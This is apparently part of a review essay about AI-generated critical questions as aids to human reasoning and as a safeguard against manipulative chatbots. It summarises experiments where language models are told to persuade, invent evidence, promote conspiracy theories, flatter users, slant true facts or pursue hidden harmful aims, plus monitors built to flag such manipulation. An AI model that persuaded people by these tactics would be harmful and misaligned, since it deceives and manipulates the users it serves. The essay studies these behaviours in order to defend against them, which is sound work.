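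Participants nevertheless tended to prefer the rounds with a facilitator, often because they felt the facilitator included everyone. But they did not share turns more equally than before. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which seems a little harsh, because a person may reasonably feel included when a summary mentions their view, even if they speak no more often.

### Influence without a standpoint

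The facilitators also changed how participants divided the money. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the six-problem version than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising version. Both versions had instructions not to introduce ideas of their own.

Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the model often repeated the splits participants had proposed, so that an unusual proposal became a reference point for the group. If they are right, a moderator can influence a decision without misquoting anyone. A rule-based moderator carries the same risk, since restating standpoints is one of its main tasks. But the analysis was exploratory, and nobody has yet compared facilitators that differ only in whether they repeat proposals.

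The shift does not show that the model was biased against the charity. Such bias is a separate danger, and Korre and colleagues cite evidence that language models have political and social biases, which can grow during a discussion. A biased moderator could follow every instruction about tone and still ask only one side for reasons. Counting the interventions against each side wouldn't reveal this, because one side may break more rules. A better test would give the moderator two copies of a discussion that differ only in which side makes the personal attack, and check whether it responds in the same way. None of these experiments did that. Cho and colleagues asked participants whether the moderator seemed fair, but each participant saw only how the moderator treated them.

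## What AI-generated questions do for human reasoners

A critical question can also help someone reading alone, without a moderator or opponent. In the 2025 shared task, the organisers scored only the questions, so the results don't show whether readers reasoned better after seeing them.

Suppose a tool shows you the question "Is Dr. Smith a dermatologist?" next to your friend's argument about sunscreen. It could help you in four ways, which studies often merge:

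- You like the tool, or feel that it has sharpened your thinking.
- You write a better argument of your own, because you have dealt with the objection.
- You notice that your friend's argument is weak.
- A month later, without the tool, somebody quotes Dr. Jones on vitamins and you ask what Dr. Jones is a doctor of.

Only the last of these shows that you have learned to ask critical questions. Whether people like a tool is the easiest to measure and the least informative. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested AI explanations rather than questions, warns against judging a system by how much people trust or prefer it. Preference and performance can rise together, but researchers have to measure both to find out. In one of the paper's experiments, people who saw explanations found the AI more helpful and got 74% of their answers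 right, compared with 68% for people who saw only its recommendations.

### Prepared questions about the news

Before proposing the "reasonable parrots", Musi worked on simpler chatbots with a similar cast of characters. *Developing Misinformation Immunity* (Musi, Carmi and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them, launched in November 2020. One teaches the public to find fallacies in news stories, and the other teaches journalists to avoid them. Both run dialogues from material the researchers prepared, rather than relying on a large language model to invent questions.

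In the public version, users first say how reliable a real news item seems. A character called Socrates then asks yes-or-no critical questions. To check for cherry-picking, for example, he asks whether the reported evidence is the only evidence available. Users who choose the wrong answer get an explanation. Aristotle explains concepts, and Gorgias challenges the user's answers.

Questions suit misleading news because the facts in it are often correct. In one of the examples for journalists, a social media post suggested that Amazon had waited until after Joe Biden's inauguration to offer help with vaccinations so that Biden would get the credit instead of Donald Trump. A reader who checked only the dates would have found nothing wrong, because Amazon did make the offer after the inauguration, but the timing alone doesn't show its motive.

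The chatbots attracted 1,700 users, who stayed for an average of three minutes and 14 seconds, and 211 people completed a voluntary questionnaire. Of these, 44% said they would recognise the fallacies in future and 50% said maybe. There was no comparison group, so these answers cannot be used to estimate an effect size, and people who answer 18 questions after such a short visit are probably the keenest users. The researchers also paid people to use the chatbots for 15 minutes and then asked whether they thought their critical thinking had changed. Musi and colleagues conclude that users perceive the chatbots as improving their critical thinking, but this finding is about how much users like the tool.

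They chose not to simply test whether people could tell true news from false, because a person may learn to distrust causal claims and still believe a particular one if there is no evidence against it. That is a fair objection to truth ratings, but researchers could still show people new arguments and ask them to point out the weak step.

The yes-or-no format also caused trouble. In the questionnaire, 85 people agreed that they had sometimes not felt ready to choose. Many critical questions are hard to answer with a yes or no. Whether Dr. Smith is biased, for example, may be a matter of degree.

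### Questions instead of explanations

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) did test whether people could spot flawed reasoning. Its 204 participants judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. The study compared three conditions: no feedback, a direct explanation from an AI system, and a question based on the information behind the system's verdict. For your friend's argument, the explanation might be that the reasoning fails because doctors don't necessarily know about skin. The question might be, "If somebody is a doctor, does it follow that they know about skin?"

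People identified flawed statements significantly better with questions than with explanations or no feedback, though a statistically significant benefit may still be small. MIT Media Lab's project page *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports a sample of 210 and adds that the questions made people want more information before making up their minds. A critical question should have this effect, although people who want to check a claim may not go on to check it.

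The result is more surprising because the system in this experiment was always correct. Anyone who always followed its explanations would have made no mistakes, so people who received them must sometimes have rejected good advice. Questions probably helped more because people had to work through the step themselves instead of just agreeing or disagreeing with the machine.

Real systems are often wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook many sound arguments for fallacies. A tool that turned such verdicts into questions would cast doubt on good arguments. The question about doctors may do less damage than a false explanation, because you can still answer yes, but an experiment with an infallible system can't show how much less.

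Readers also need to accept sound arguments as well as spot flawed ones, and a gain on flawed statements alone could come from distrusting everything. Musi and colleagues cite a study of 1,777 players of *Go Viral!*, a game about misinformation. Right after playing, people were more sceptical of both real and fake news, and better resistance to false information appeared only a week later. A test of critical questions should therefore include sound arguments and measure effects after a delay.

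Microsoft's design guide *AI-framed questioning* cites the experiment and suggests placing questions beside a model's output so that people rely on it less blindly. The guide also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them on their own users.

### A Socratic tutor for fallacies

A single question may not change the mind of someone who finds a fallacy convincing. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor, LFTutor, that therefore argues with the student over several turns.

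A pilot study first examined how an ordinary model teaches. GPT-4o played both tutor and student in 100 dialogues about fallacious statements from American presidential debates, and three people reviewed the dialogues for problems. In 35% of them, the tutor drifted off topic, for instance by proposing solutions to the political issue. In 43%, it named a fallacy, such as "ad hominem", without properly explaining it. In 53%, it never openly challenged the student, and in 90%, it relied on the same advice to consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. That advice fits any argument, so it has the same weakness as the generic questions that annotators reject.

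LFTutor uses Toulmin's model of argument. In one example, a student believes that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. The weak part is the warrant, the assumption that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. The tutor works in four steps:

1. It compares the student's latest point with a list of earlier disagreements. If the student is repeating a point, it asks for a new argument.
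2. It works out whether the student wants an explanation, lacks evidence, has left out an assumption or has made a complete but flawed argument.
3. It picks one matching response: explain, ask for evidence, question the assumption or refute the argument. If several would fit, it takes the earliest in that order.
4. It writes the reply, and another model checks that the reply follows the chosen approach and stays on topic.

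Shi and colleagues compared LFTutor with GPT-4o, given either a plain prompt or one that listed the problems to avoid. Each tutor held 1,000 dialogues with a simulated student, and another model judged the dialogues. In a separate trial, 20 people argued with both LFTutor and GPT-4o with the plain prompt for five to ten rounds each and rated the tutors from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the eight problems.

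| What the tutor should do | Plain prompt (% of dialogues) | Prompt listing problems (%) | LFTutor (%) | People's rating, plain prompt | People's rating, LFTutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on topic | 69 | 74 | 85 | 1.65 | 3.30 |
| Keep its position | 9 | 48 | 88 | 1.75 | 3.10 |
| Ask for evidence | 11 | 96 | 96 | 2.65 | 4.20 |
| Explain fallacy names | 49 | 28 | 95 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Lead the discussion | 4 | 42 | 44 | 2.90 | 4.00 |

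Listing the problems in the prompt was enough to make the model ask for evidence, but the model also more often named fallacies without explaining them. When the researchers removed the check in the fourth step, the share of dialogues in which LFTutor asked for evidence fell from 96% to 55%. The full system's advantage may shrink with better models. The system raised GPT-4o's average over all eight problems by 53 points but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only about eight, because Gemini already did well with the plain prompt.

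People rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 and the plain version's at 3.35. The difference is statistically significant, but the plain version was the weaker of the two alternatives. More importantly, Shi and colleagues did not test whether people could find a fallacy afterwards. Their results show that LFTutor behaves more like a good teacher and that people notice, but not whether people learn more from it.

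The simulated dialogues are a limited guide to teaching people. The simulated students gave tidy arguments and seldom challenged the tutor, while the human participants offered counterexamples, called the tutor's scenarios too ideal, or complained that it didn't care about their opinion.

The second row of the table has a further problem, because the judging model counted it as a failure if the tutor came to agree that a statement was logically valid. The dataset's annotators had labelled all the statements as fallacies, but participants had voted that the two used in the human trial were valid. Careful readers often disagree about fallacies, so the student will sometimes be right, and a tutor that never concedes will then break the concluding rule. Such a tutor could also teach people to see fallacies in acceptable arguments. Adding sound arguments to the material and giving the tutor credit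 for conceding when it should would show whether it has this problem.

### Questions before suggestions

Students who write their own arguments face a different temptation, which is to let the model write for them. Bi, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Prober.ai*, describe a writing website that holds back its help until the student has answered a question. It uses GPT-5.6 and works like this:

1. The student submits an essay and chooses a critic. "Reviewer #2" asks four questions, about the main claim, the reasoning, counterarguments and the scope or implications. "Confused Reader" asks for one clarification and invites the student to think of alternatives.
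2. The student writes a defence in reply to a question.
3. A simple program checks the defence. It looks for at least 18 words, a word such as "because" or "however", and some overlap with the question. If the defence falls short, the student gets a hint about what is missing.
4. If the defence passes, the model either asks for more thought or gives a short suggestion for revising the essay.

In the first step, the prompt and the output format restrict the model to asking questions. The prompt forbids it from rewriting the essay, calling anything "weak" or "unclear", asking yes-or-no questions or leading the student towards an answer. The output format allows only questions and the passages they refer to, and the program discards any quoted passage that does not appear in the essay.

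The format guarantees that the model fills in the right fields, but not that its questions are good. The site's sample essay, for example, argues for driverless cars. A question like "Have you considered that their sensors may fail in snow?" would give the student an objection that they could have found themselves. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the questions varies and that nothing filters out weak ones.

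The check on the defence is easier to get around. Bi and colleagues say that "cognitive effort provably precedes support", which is too strong, because a student can pad the defence to 18 words, add "because" and repeat a few words from the question, or ask another chatbot to write it. The model may catch some of this in the fourth step. The check still improves on the first prototype, which released its suggestion after a single typed character.

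The evidence so far is that the site works as designed on sample essays. Bi and colleagues state that they have no controlled data. They cite a 2021 study by Latifi and colleagues in which students argued and learned better when their classmates gave feedback as questions rather than as conventional comments. This supports giving feedback as questions, though those questions came from people. Bi and colleagues plan a controlled study of essay quality, engagement and revisions, including a comparison of feedback with and without the compulsory defence. To find out what students have learned, they would also need an essay written later without the site.

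### Grading what people write

Any such study needs a way to tell whether arguments have improved. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had 36 master's students in Sweden get an argument from a chatbot and write a counterargument of at least 300 words without AI. A teacher, two fellow students and six models then graded each text from 1 to 5 on focus, logic, content, style, correctness and references. The researchers excluded one student, who admitted that AI had written most of the text.

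The teacher's average mark for logic in the students' counterarguments was 4.3. Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the exercise promotes critical thinking, because the counterarguments contain logic. But they had no earlier essays for comparison and no group that did a different exercise, so the marks can't show whether the students improved.

The study also shows that automatic grading can be unreliable. One text cited no literature, and another had four relevant references. The teacher gave them 1 and 5 for references, while ChatGPT 5.2 Instant gave them 2 and 3 and gave both texts the same marks on everything else. According to its comments on both texts, it judged content by word count, checked references by looking for years or links, and used neutral values for the rest. A grader like this would reward students for writing more, whether or not a critical question had helped them think.

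Adewumi and colleagues report that the models generally agree with people. They cite values on Gwet's AC2, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.33 for five of the six models and 0.17 for Llama 4. That would be modest agreement, and the figures probably don't measure agreement on individual essays. For seven of the eight graders other than the teacher, the published value equals the share of the six average marks that match the teacher's after rounding. Gemini, for instance, matches on two of the six, which gives 0.33. A model could match every average and still rank the 35 essays in the wrong order.

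### Whether people keep asking

All the AI tools described above find the point to question for the user. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the question directed people to the doubtful step. Prober.ai makes students think before it helps them, but they practise answering questions rather than asking them. Someone could answer many questions about sources this way and still not think to ask about Dr. Jones.

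The worry is greater for tools that are always on. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that scans web pages, highlights passages with fallacies, and offers probing and chat features to make readers think. Readers might come to treat everything it leaves unmarked as sound, and so examine most of what they read less carefully than before.

Some evidence suggests that AI help reduces mental effort, though it doesn't come from tools that only ask questions. Bi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. People who used ChatGPT showed weaker signs of active engagement than those who used a search engine or no tool. But ChatGPT could write the text for them, while someone given only a question still has to answer it. The study gives a reason to measure whether people come to depend on supplied questions,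 but it doesn't show that they do.

Defenders of these tools can reply that teachers also supply questions at first and gradually stop. A tool could begin by asking "Is Dr. Smith a dermatologist?", move on to "What would you want to know about the source?", and finally show only the argument. This seems realistic for the most common schemes, since Walton's six questions about experts are few enough to remember.

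AI help can also make people more capable. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), an AI explained how its reasoning differed from what a person would probably have thought. These explanations improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. A questioning tool could similarly ask about the step that a particular reader tends to overlook.

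But that study tested explanations, and none of the results above comes from a tool that withdrew its questions. Gradual withdrawal is sensible but still needs a trial. One group could receive questions throughout, another fewer and fewer questions, and a third direct explanations. Some weeks later, everyone would read new arguments, some sound and some flawed, without being told to look for problems. The delay matters because Musi and colleagues cite research in which the benefits of reading fact-checks had faded within weeks. The researchers would also have to supervise the test, because AI detectors could not reliably identify who had worked alone. When Adewumi and colleagues ran their students' texts through two detectors, the results differed by an average of 26 percentage points.

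None of these studies tested whether questions help people resist an AI that is trying to persuade them. Most of the arguments they used were fixed texts, which cannot reply. A persuasive chatbot can immediately give a plausible answer to a question like "Is Dr. Smith a dermatologist?", and the person who asked then has to judge that answer.

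## Critical questions as a safeguard against manipulative AI argument

Suppose a company that sells sunhats runs a chatbot, which tells you that you need no sunscreen today because Dr. Smith says nobody needs it in May. A questioning tool on your phone shows you "Is Dr. Smith a dermatologist?" You look up Dr. Smith, find a historian, and put on sunscreen. For critical questions to protect you like this, five things have to be true:

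1. The manipulation leaves a flaw in the argument.
2. The questioner asks about that flaw.
3. You take the question seriously.
4. You can get a trustworthy answer.
5. The questioner is independent of the persuader.

When all five hold, you can reject the argument. But any one can fail while the others hold, and how often that happens depends on how AI systems persuade people in practice.

### What makes AI persuasive

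*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model was told to persuade the person of a set position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. Telling it to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

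Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the set-ups estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. A large Llama model told to make up information made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

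These results partly favor critical questions, because an argument made of factual claims is easy to question. But asking for evidence invites the chatbot to make more factual claims, the tactic that persuades people most, and three questions can't cover a conversation with six or seven false claims.

More obviously manipulative techniques appear to matter less than one might expect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one condition it had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

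In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Yet the extra cues often made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, and maligning other groups with more. But the model may have appealed to fear mainly when it was already failing to persuade.

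The table pairs some techniques from these and other studies with a critical question that could expose them.

| Technique | Possible question | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Where can I read the study? | The persuader can invent a source too. |
| Pressure to conform | Might the majority be mistaken? | The wish to fit in may remain. |
| False urgency | What happens if I wait a week? | The persuader may invent a deadline. |
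| Appeal to fear | How likely is the harm? | The fear may outlast the answer. |
| True facts in a slanted order | What are the drawbacks? | The text may already list them all. |
| Flattery | None that fits well | The compliment is not a premise. |

### Manipulation without a false step

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how an institution's goal affects the way models present true facts. Each of the 160 scenarios had six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against. Twelve models summarised the facts twice, once as neutral advisers and once for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up for a financial product.

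When given the goal, the models still included about 99% of the facts on both sides. But all twelve described the facts in language that suited the goal, and eleven put significantly more of the favourable facts before the unfavourable ones. The researchers' example of slanted wording is describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

A critical question can challenge what the wording implies. "Just" implies that the sum is small, so you can ask what it is small compared with. But the order of the facts isn't a premise you can question, and if you ask about the drawbacks, the model can point out that it listed them at the end of its summary. The scores measure the texts, not readers' decisions, so the harm from ordering alone may be small.

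A selection of true facts is easier to question when it supports a false conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had Americans name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. When told to argue for the theory using only accurate claims, GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points out of 100. It could do this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The flaw in such an argument is in the step from the facts to the conclusion, so checking each claim separately would miss it, but asking what else could explain the facts would expose it.

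Flattery is a clearer counterexample. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o praise people's taste or instincts at set points in a conversation and then make a suggestion. People accepted 77% of these suggestions, more than with any of the four other kinds of manipulation, but reported only 4% of the messages as manipulative. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success. Deleting the compliment leaves the argument unchanged. A questioner can test the suggestion, but it will find nothing wrong if the suggestion is one of several reasonable options.

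### How often three questions find the weak point

Suppose that each question is useful with probability 0.676, the winning score in the 2025 shared task, and that the three questions about a text are independent. Then the probabilities are:

- at least one useful question: 1 − (1 − 0.676)³ = 1 − 0.034 ≈ 0.97
- three useful questions: 0.676³ ≈ 0.31

You would almost always see a useful question, but 69% of the time you would also see at least one poor question and would have to work out which ones were useful.

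The 97% is too optimistic, because questions about the same text tend to succeed or fail together. One model usually writes all three from one reading of the text, so if it misunderstands who is arguing for what, all three will probably be bad. Some texts are also harder than others. Calvo Figueras and colleagues report that one team's models tended to fail on emotionally charged and subjective content, which is where a person may most need help.

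Suppose, for example, that 80% of texts are easy, with each question useful 80% of the time, and 20% are hard, with each question useful only 18% of the time. The average is still 67.6%, but the chance that at least one of the three questions is useful falls to 88% overall and 45% for the hard texts. If the three questions always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be 67.6%.

A useful question can also miss the manipulation. If the sunhat company's chatbot makes four arguments and only the one about Dr. Smith is deceptive, perhaps a quarter of useful questions will concern that one. Each question would then have a 17% chance of finding the deception, and three independent questions would find it only 43% of the time.

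### Whether people act on a warning

In the AI Watchdog experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with GPT-4o. The researchers had scripted 10 of its 28 messages to be manipulative. For example, one praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. For some participants, an animated dog barked when a separate model detected manipulation. The alert named the suspected type of manipulation and prompted them to reconsider the exchange.

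People who could dismiss the prompt followed 53.7% of the slanted recommendations, while people without the tool followed 71.7%. In the first group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% in the second. People who had to write a reply before the conversation could continue followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups.

This is encouraging because people chose better even though the tool didn't tell them what to choose. But each group had only 30 people, and since the dog also named the type of manipulation, the warning may have mattered more than the prompt to think. The figures also cover only slanted recommendations, so they don't show whether people became warier of good advice.

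Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect from telling people directly about the manipulation. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a model with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering somebody who asked about money towards risky decisions. Without help, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards that aim. When an interface labelled the model's tactics and explained its hidden aims, they moved 3.3 points.

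The labels were reliable because the manipulative model had to plan its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface showed people the plan. An ordinary tool would have to infer the tactic from the text. When Smith and colleagues tried this, agreement between a language model and two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.01 to 0.11, and agreement between the annotators was only 0.35 to 0.49. The large effect therefore shows how well people can resist manipulation when they have nearly perfect information about the tactic, which a questioner will seldom have.

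The messages people wrote after seeing the labels suggest they could use help asking questions. They challenged the model's reasoning in 12.7% of their messages but asked for sources or proof in only 1.1%. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance. People who argued back more often also changed their beliefs slightly less, but they may have been more sceptical from the start.

### Getting an answer you can trust

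The easiest way to get an answer to a critical question is to ask the chatbot. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in longer conversations, has a category for one possible response, "doubling down", in which the model refuses to admit an error the user has pointed out and instead changes the subject, argues in a circle or produces new justifications. If you ask whether Dr. Smith is a dermatologist, the sunhat company's chatbot can say yes and invent twenty years of clinical practice. It can make up good answers to all six of Walton's questions about experts, and the argument will then look stronger than if you hadn't asked.

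One participant in the study by Costello and colleagues rated the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour at 49 out of 100. After GPT-4o argued for it with invented evidence, the rating rose to 99. In another of their experiments, people rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than the one that argued against them. This makes sense, since listeners are unlikely to have heard invented facts before.

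People also don't easily learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable. Jones and colleagues had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discuss five of them with a model. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate model 67% of the time and on the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

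The participants were told not to look anything up, which makes the experiment harsher than most real situations, where you could search for Dr. Smith. But if a chatbot recommends a career or an investment, you may have to wait years to find out whether the advice was good.

Answers from outside the conversation can work very well. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told people that the model had misled them and had another copy of it rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. The participant in the chemtrails example ended at 10. The damage was reversible, but this may be because people tend to believe whichever AI they talked to last, which would be less reassuring.

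### A critic that works for the persuader

The sunhat company could build the questioner into its own chatbot. "You may wonder whether other doctors agree with Dr. Smith," it might write, and then list several who do. The question is good and would probably earn the label "useful". But the company chose it because the chatbot has an answer ready, and the chatbot never raises the question about Dr. Smith's doctorate. You could easily come away thinking the argument had survived criticism.

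Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore kept their monitor separate from the chatbot, so that it would not have to share the chatbot provider's incentives. But separate ownership may not be enough, because a persuader and a questioner that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, may overlook the same weak points. The interface that Smith and colleagues tested depended even more directly on the persuader, since anyone who wanted to manipulate people could make the model leave its real tactics out of the plan.

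### What the appearance of a question tells you

Bayes' rule shows when a critical question that a tool displays beside an argument is good reason to conclude that something is wrong with the argument. Let M stand for a manipulative argument, S for a sound one, and Q for the appearance of a useful question. Assume that every argument is either manipulative or sound.

P(M | Q) = P(Q | M) P(M) / [P(Q | M) P(M) + P(Q | S) P(S)]

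If both kinds of argument draw useful questions equally often, P(Q | M) equals P(Q | S). The two terms cancel and leave P(M), the probability you started with. For example, suppose that 20% of arguments are manipulative and that 97% of both kinds draw a useful question:

P(M | Q) = (0.97 × 0.20) / (0.97 × 0.20 + 0.97 × 0.80) = 0.20

If a model raises critical questions about sound and manipulative arguments at the same rate, a question doesn't help you tell which kind you are reading. Nobody knows whether the rates are equal, because the critical-questions benchmark doesn't label arguments as sound or manipulative. But the systems in the shared task had to write three questions about every text, so the presence of questions could not distinguish one text from another.

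The answers can help identify manipulation. Suppose speakers fail to give a good answer for 80% of manipulative arguments and for 20% of sound ones, perhaps in the latter case because they have forgotten the details. After a failed answer, the probability of manipulation rises from 20% to 50%. If the persuader is fluent enough to fail for only 30% of its manipulative arguments, the probability rises to just 27%. So a chatbot that can invent answers makes questions less informative as well as harder to settle.

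If a tool stays silent until it suspects manipulation, its flags should be more common when manipulation is present. The classifier in AI Watchdog flagged on average 8.7 of the 10 messages scripted as manipulative and 4.4 of the other 18, so about two-thirds of its flags were correct if the script is taken as the truth. But the researchers had made over a third of the messages manipulative. If only 2% were, a classifier with the same rates would be correct in about 7% of its flags, and the rest would cast doubt on honest messages.

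### Questions that spread doubt

Critical questions can also be used to make people distrust a sound argument. Suppose a health agency recommends a vaccine. "Who paid for the trials?" and "Did they include people like you?" are good questions, and both have answers. A campaign that posts them under every announcement without the answers can create doubt without making a false claim. A chatbot could do the same in private by questioning every source on one side and none on the other. Akbulut and colleagues found that one of the manipulative cues they tracked, making people doubt their environment, was associated with greater success.

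None of Walton's questions distinguishes an honest questioner from this campaign. The concluding rule doesn't help much either, because the campaign isn't taking part in a discussion and won't be there when the agency replies.

Defenders of critical questions reply that a question asks readers to think about an argument without passing judgement on it. Bayes' rule supports them, since a reader who understood the rule would not trust an argument less merely because someone had questioned it. Real readers may not think this way. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which games that taught people about manipulation made them more sceptical without making them better at telling true from false.

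Guo and colleagues' own experiment is more encouraging. They taught some of their 749 American participants about 13 groups of persuasion strategies that are common in false claims, such as appeals to authority or fear. Some of those taught also read a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. All participants then rated the believability of 20 claims from 1 to 7. The average rating for true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, so the lesson didn't make people more sceptical of true claims, even without the reminder. It didn't significantly improve people's judgement overall either, although the version with the reminder helped with claims on unfamiliar topics.

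The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models tested. When the model learned about the strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder added, it rated true claims higher and false claims lower. A questioning tool that uses a model to decide which arguments look suspicious may need the same reminder in its prompt.

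The defenders' reply is therefore plausible, but it fits some tools better than others. A barking dog that names a type of manipulation comes close to a verdict, whatever the wording of the prompt beside it. A tool that questioned every argument and displayed good answers as prominently as the questions would be much closer to a prompt to think, though it would also be more tiring to use.

### A tool, a norm or a moderator

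A questioner on the user's side is the easiest to keep independent, because the user can choose it and it works even if the persuader does not cooperate. But it has access only to the conversation, not to the persuader's aims or instructions, and it has to read everything the user writes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an openly available model partly so that a later version could run on the user's own device, but their prototype sent the conversation to a server.

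Developers could instead build the norms into the persuading model, so that people are protected without having to notice or do anything. Costello and colleagues found that a simple instruction to use accurate arguments cut GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but barely changed its success at arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all and often argued against it.

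They also tested four newer models without that instruction, and with explicit permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told these models to promote a theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory (%) | Change in belief (points) | False claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | +23.2 | 41 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | +20.9 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | +16.1 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | −14.0 | 4 |

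GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions. Claude persuaded people at least as well as Grok and Gemini, even though the share of its claims that were false was about half theirs, so a norm against lying would not be enough. A model could make only true claims and still change the subject when you ask about Dr. Smith's field, so it would also have to follow the discussion rules, above all the obligation to defend.

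Norms in the model also depend on whoever controls it, and a manipulator can choose or train a model without them. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by having another model pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies. The sunhat company could use the same method.

A third-party moderator could put your questions to the chatbot and insist on an answer. It could also stop the chatbot from making a new claim until it had defended or withdrawn the last one. That would directly address conversations with 22 claims, and coded rules like those in PERSUASIO could enforce part of it. But a moderator would still need to recognise an evasive answer, and the facilitator that Parisi and colleagues tested seldom asked for reasons even when it detected unexplained agreement.

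Nobody has tested such a moderator against a manipulative chatbot. ARGSBASE comes closest, but its debating models were told to collaborate. Most chatbot conversations are also private, so the company running the chatbot would have to allow the moderator. A company that wants to manipulate its customers has no reason to allow it unless a law or a platform requires it.
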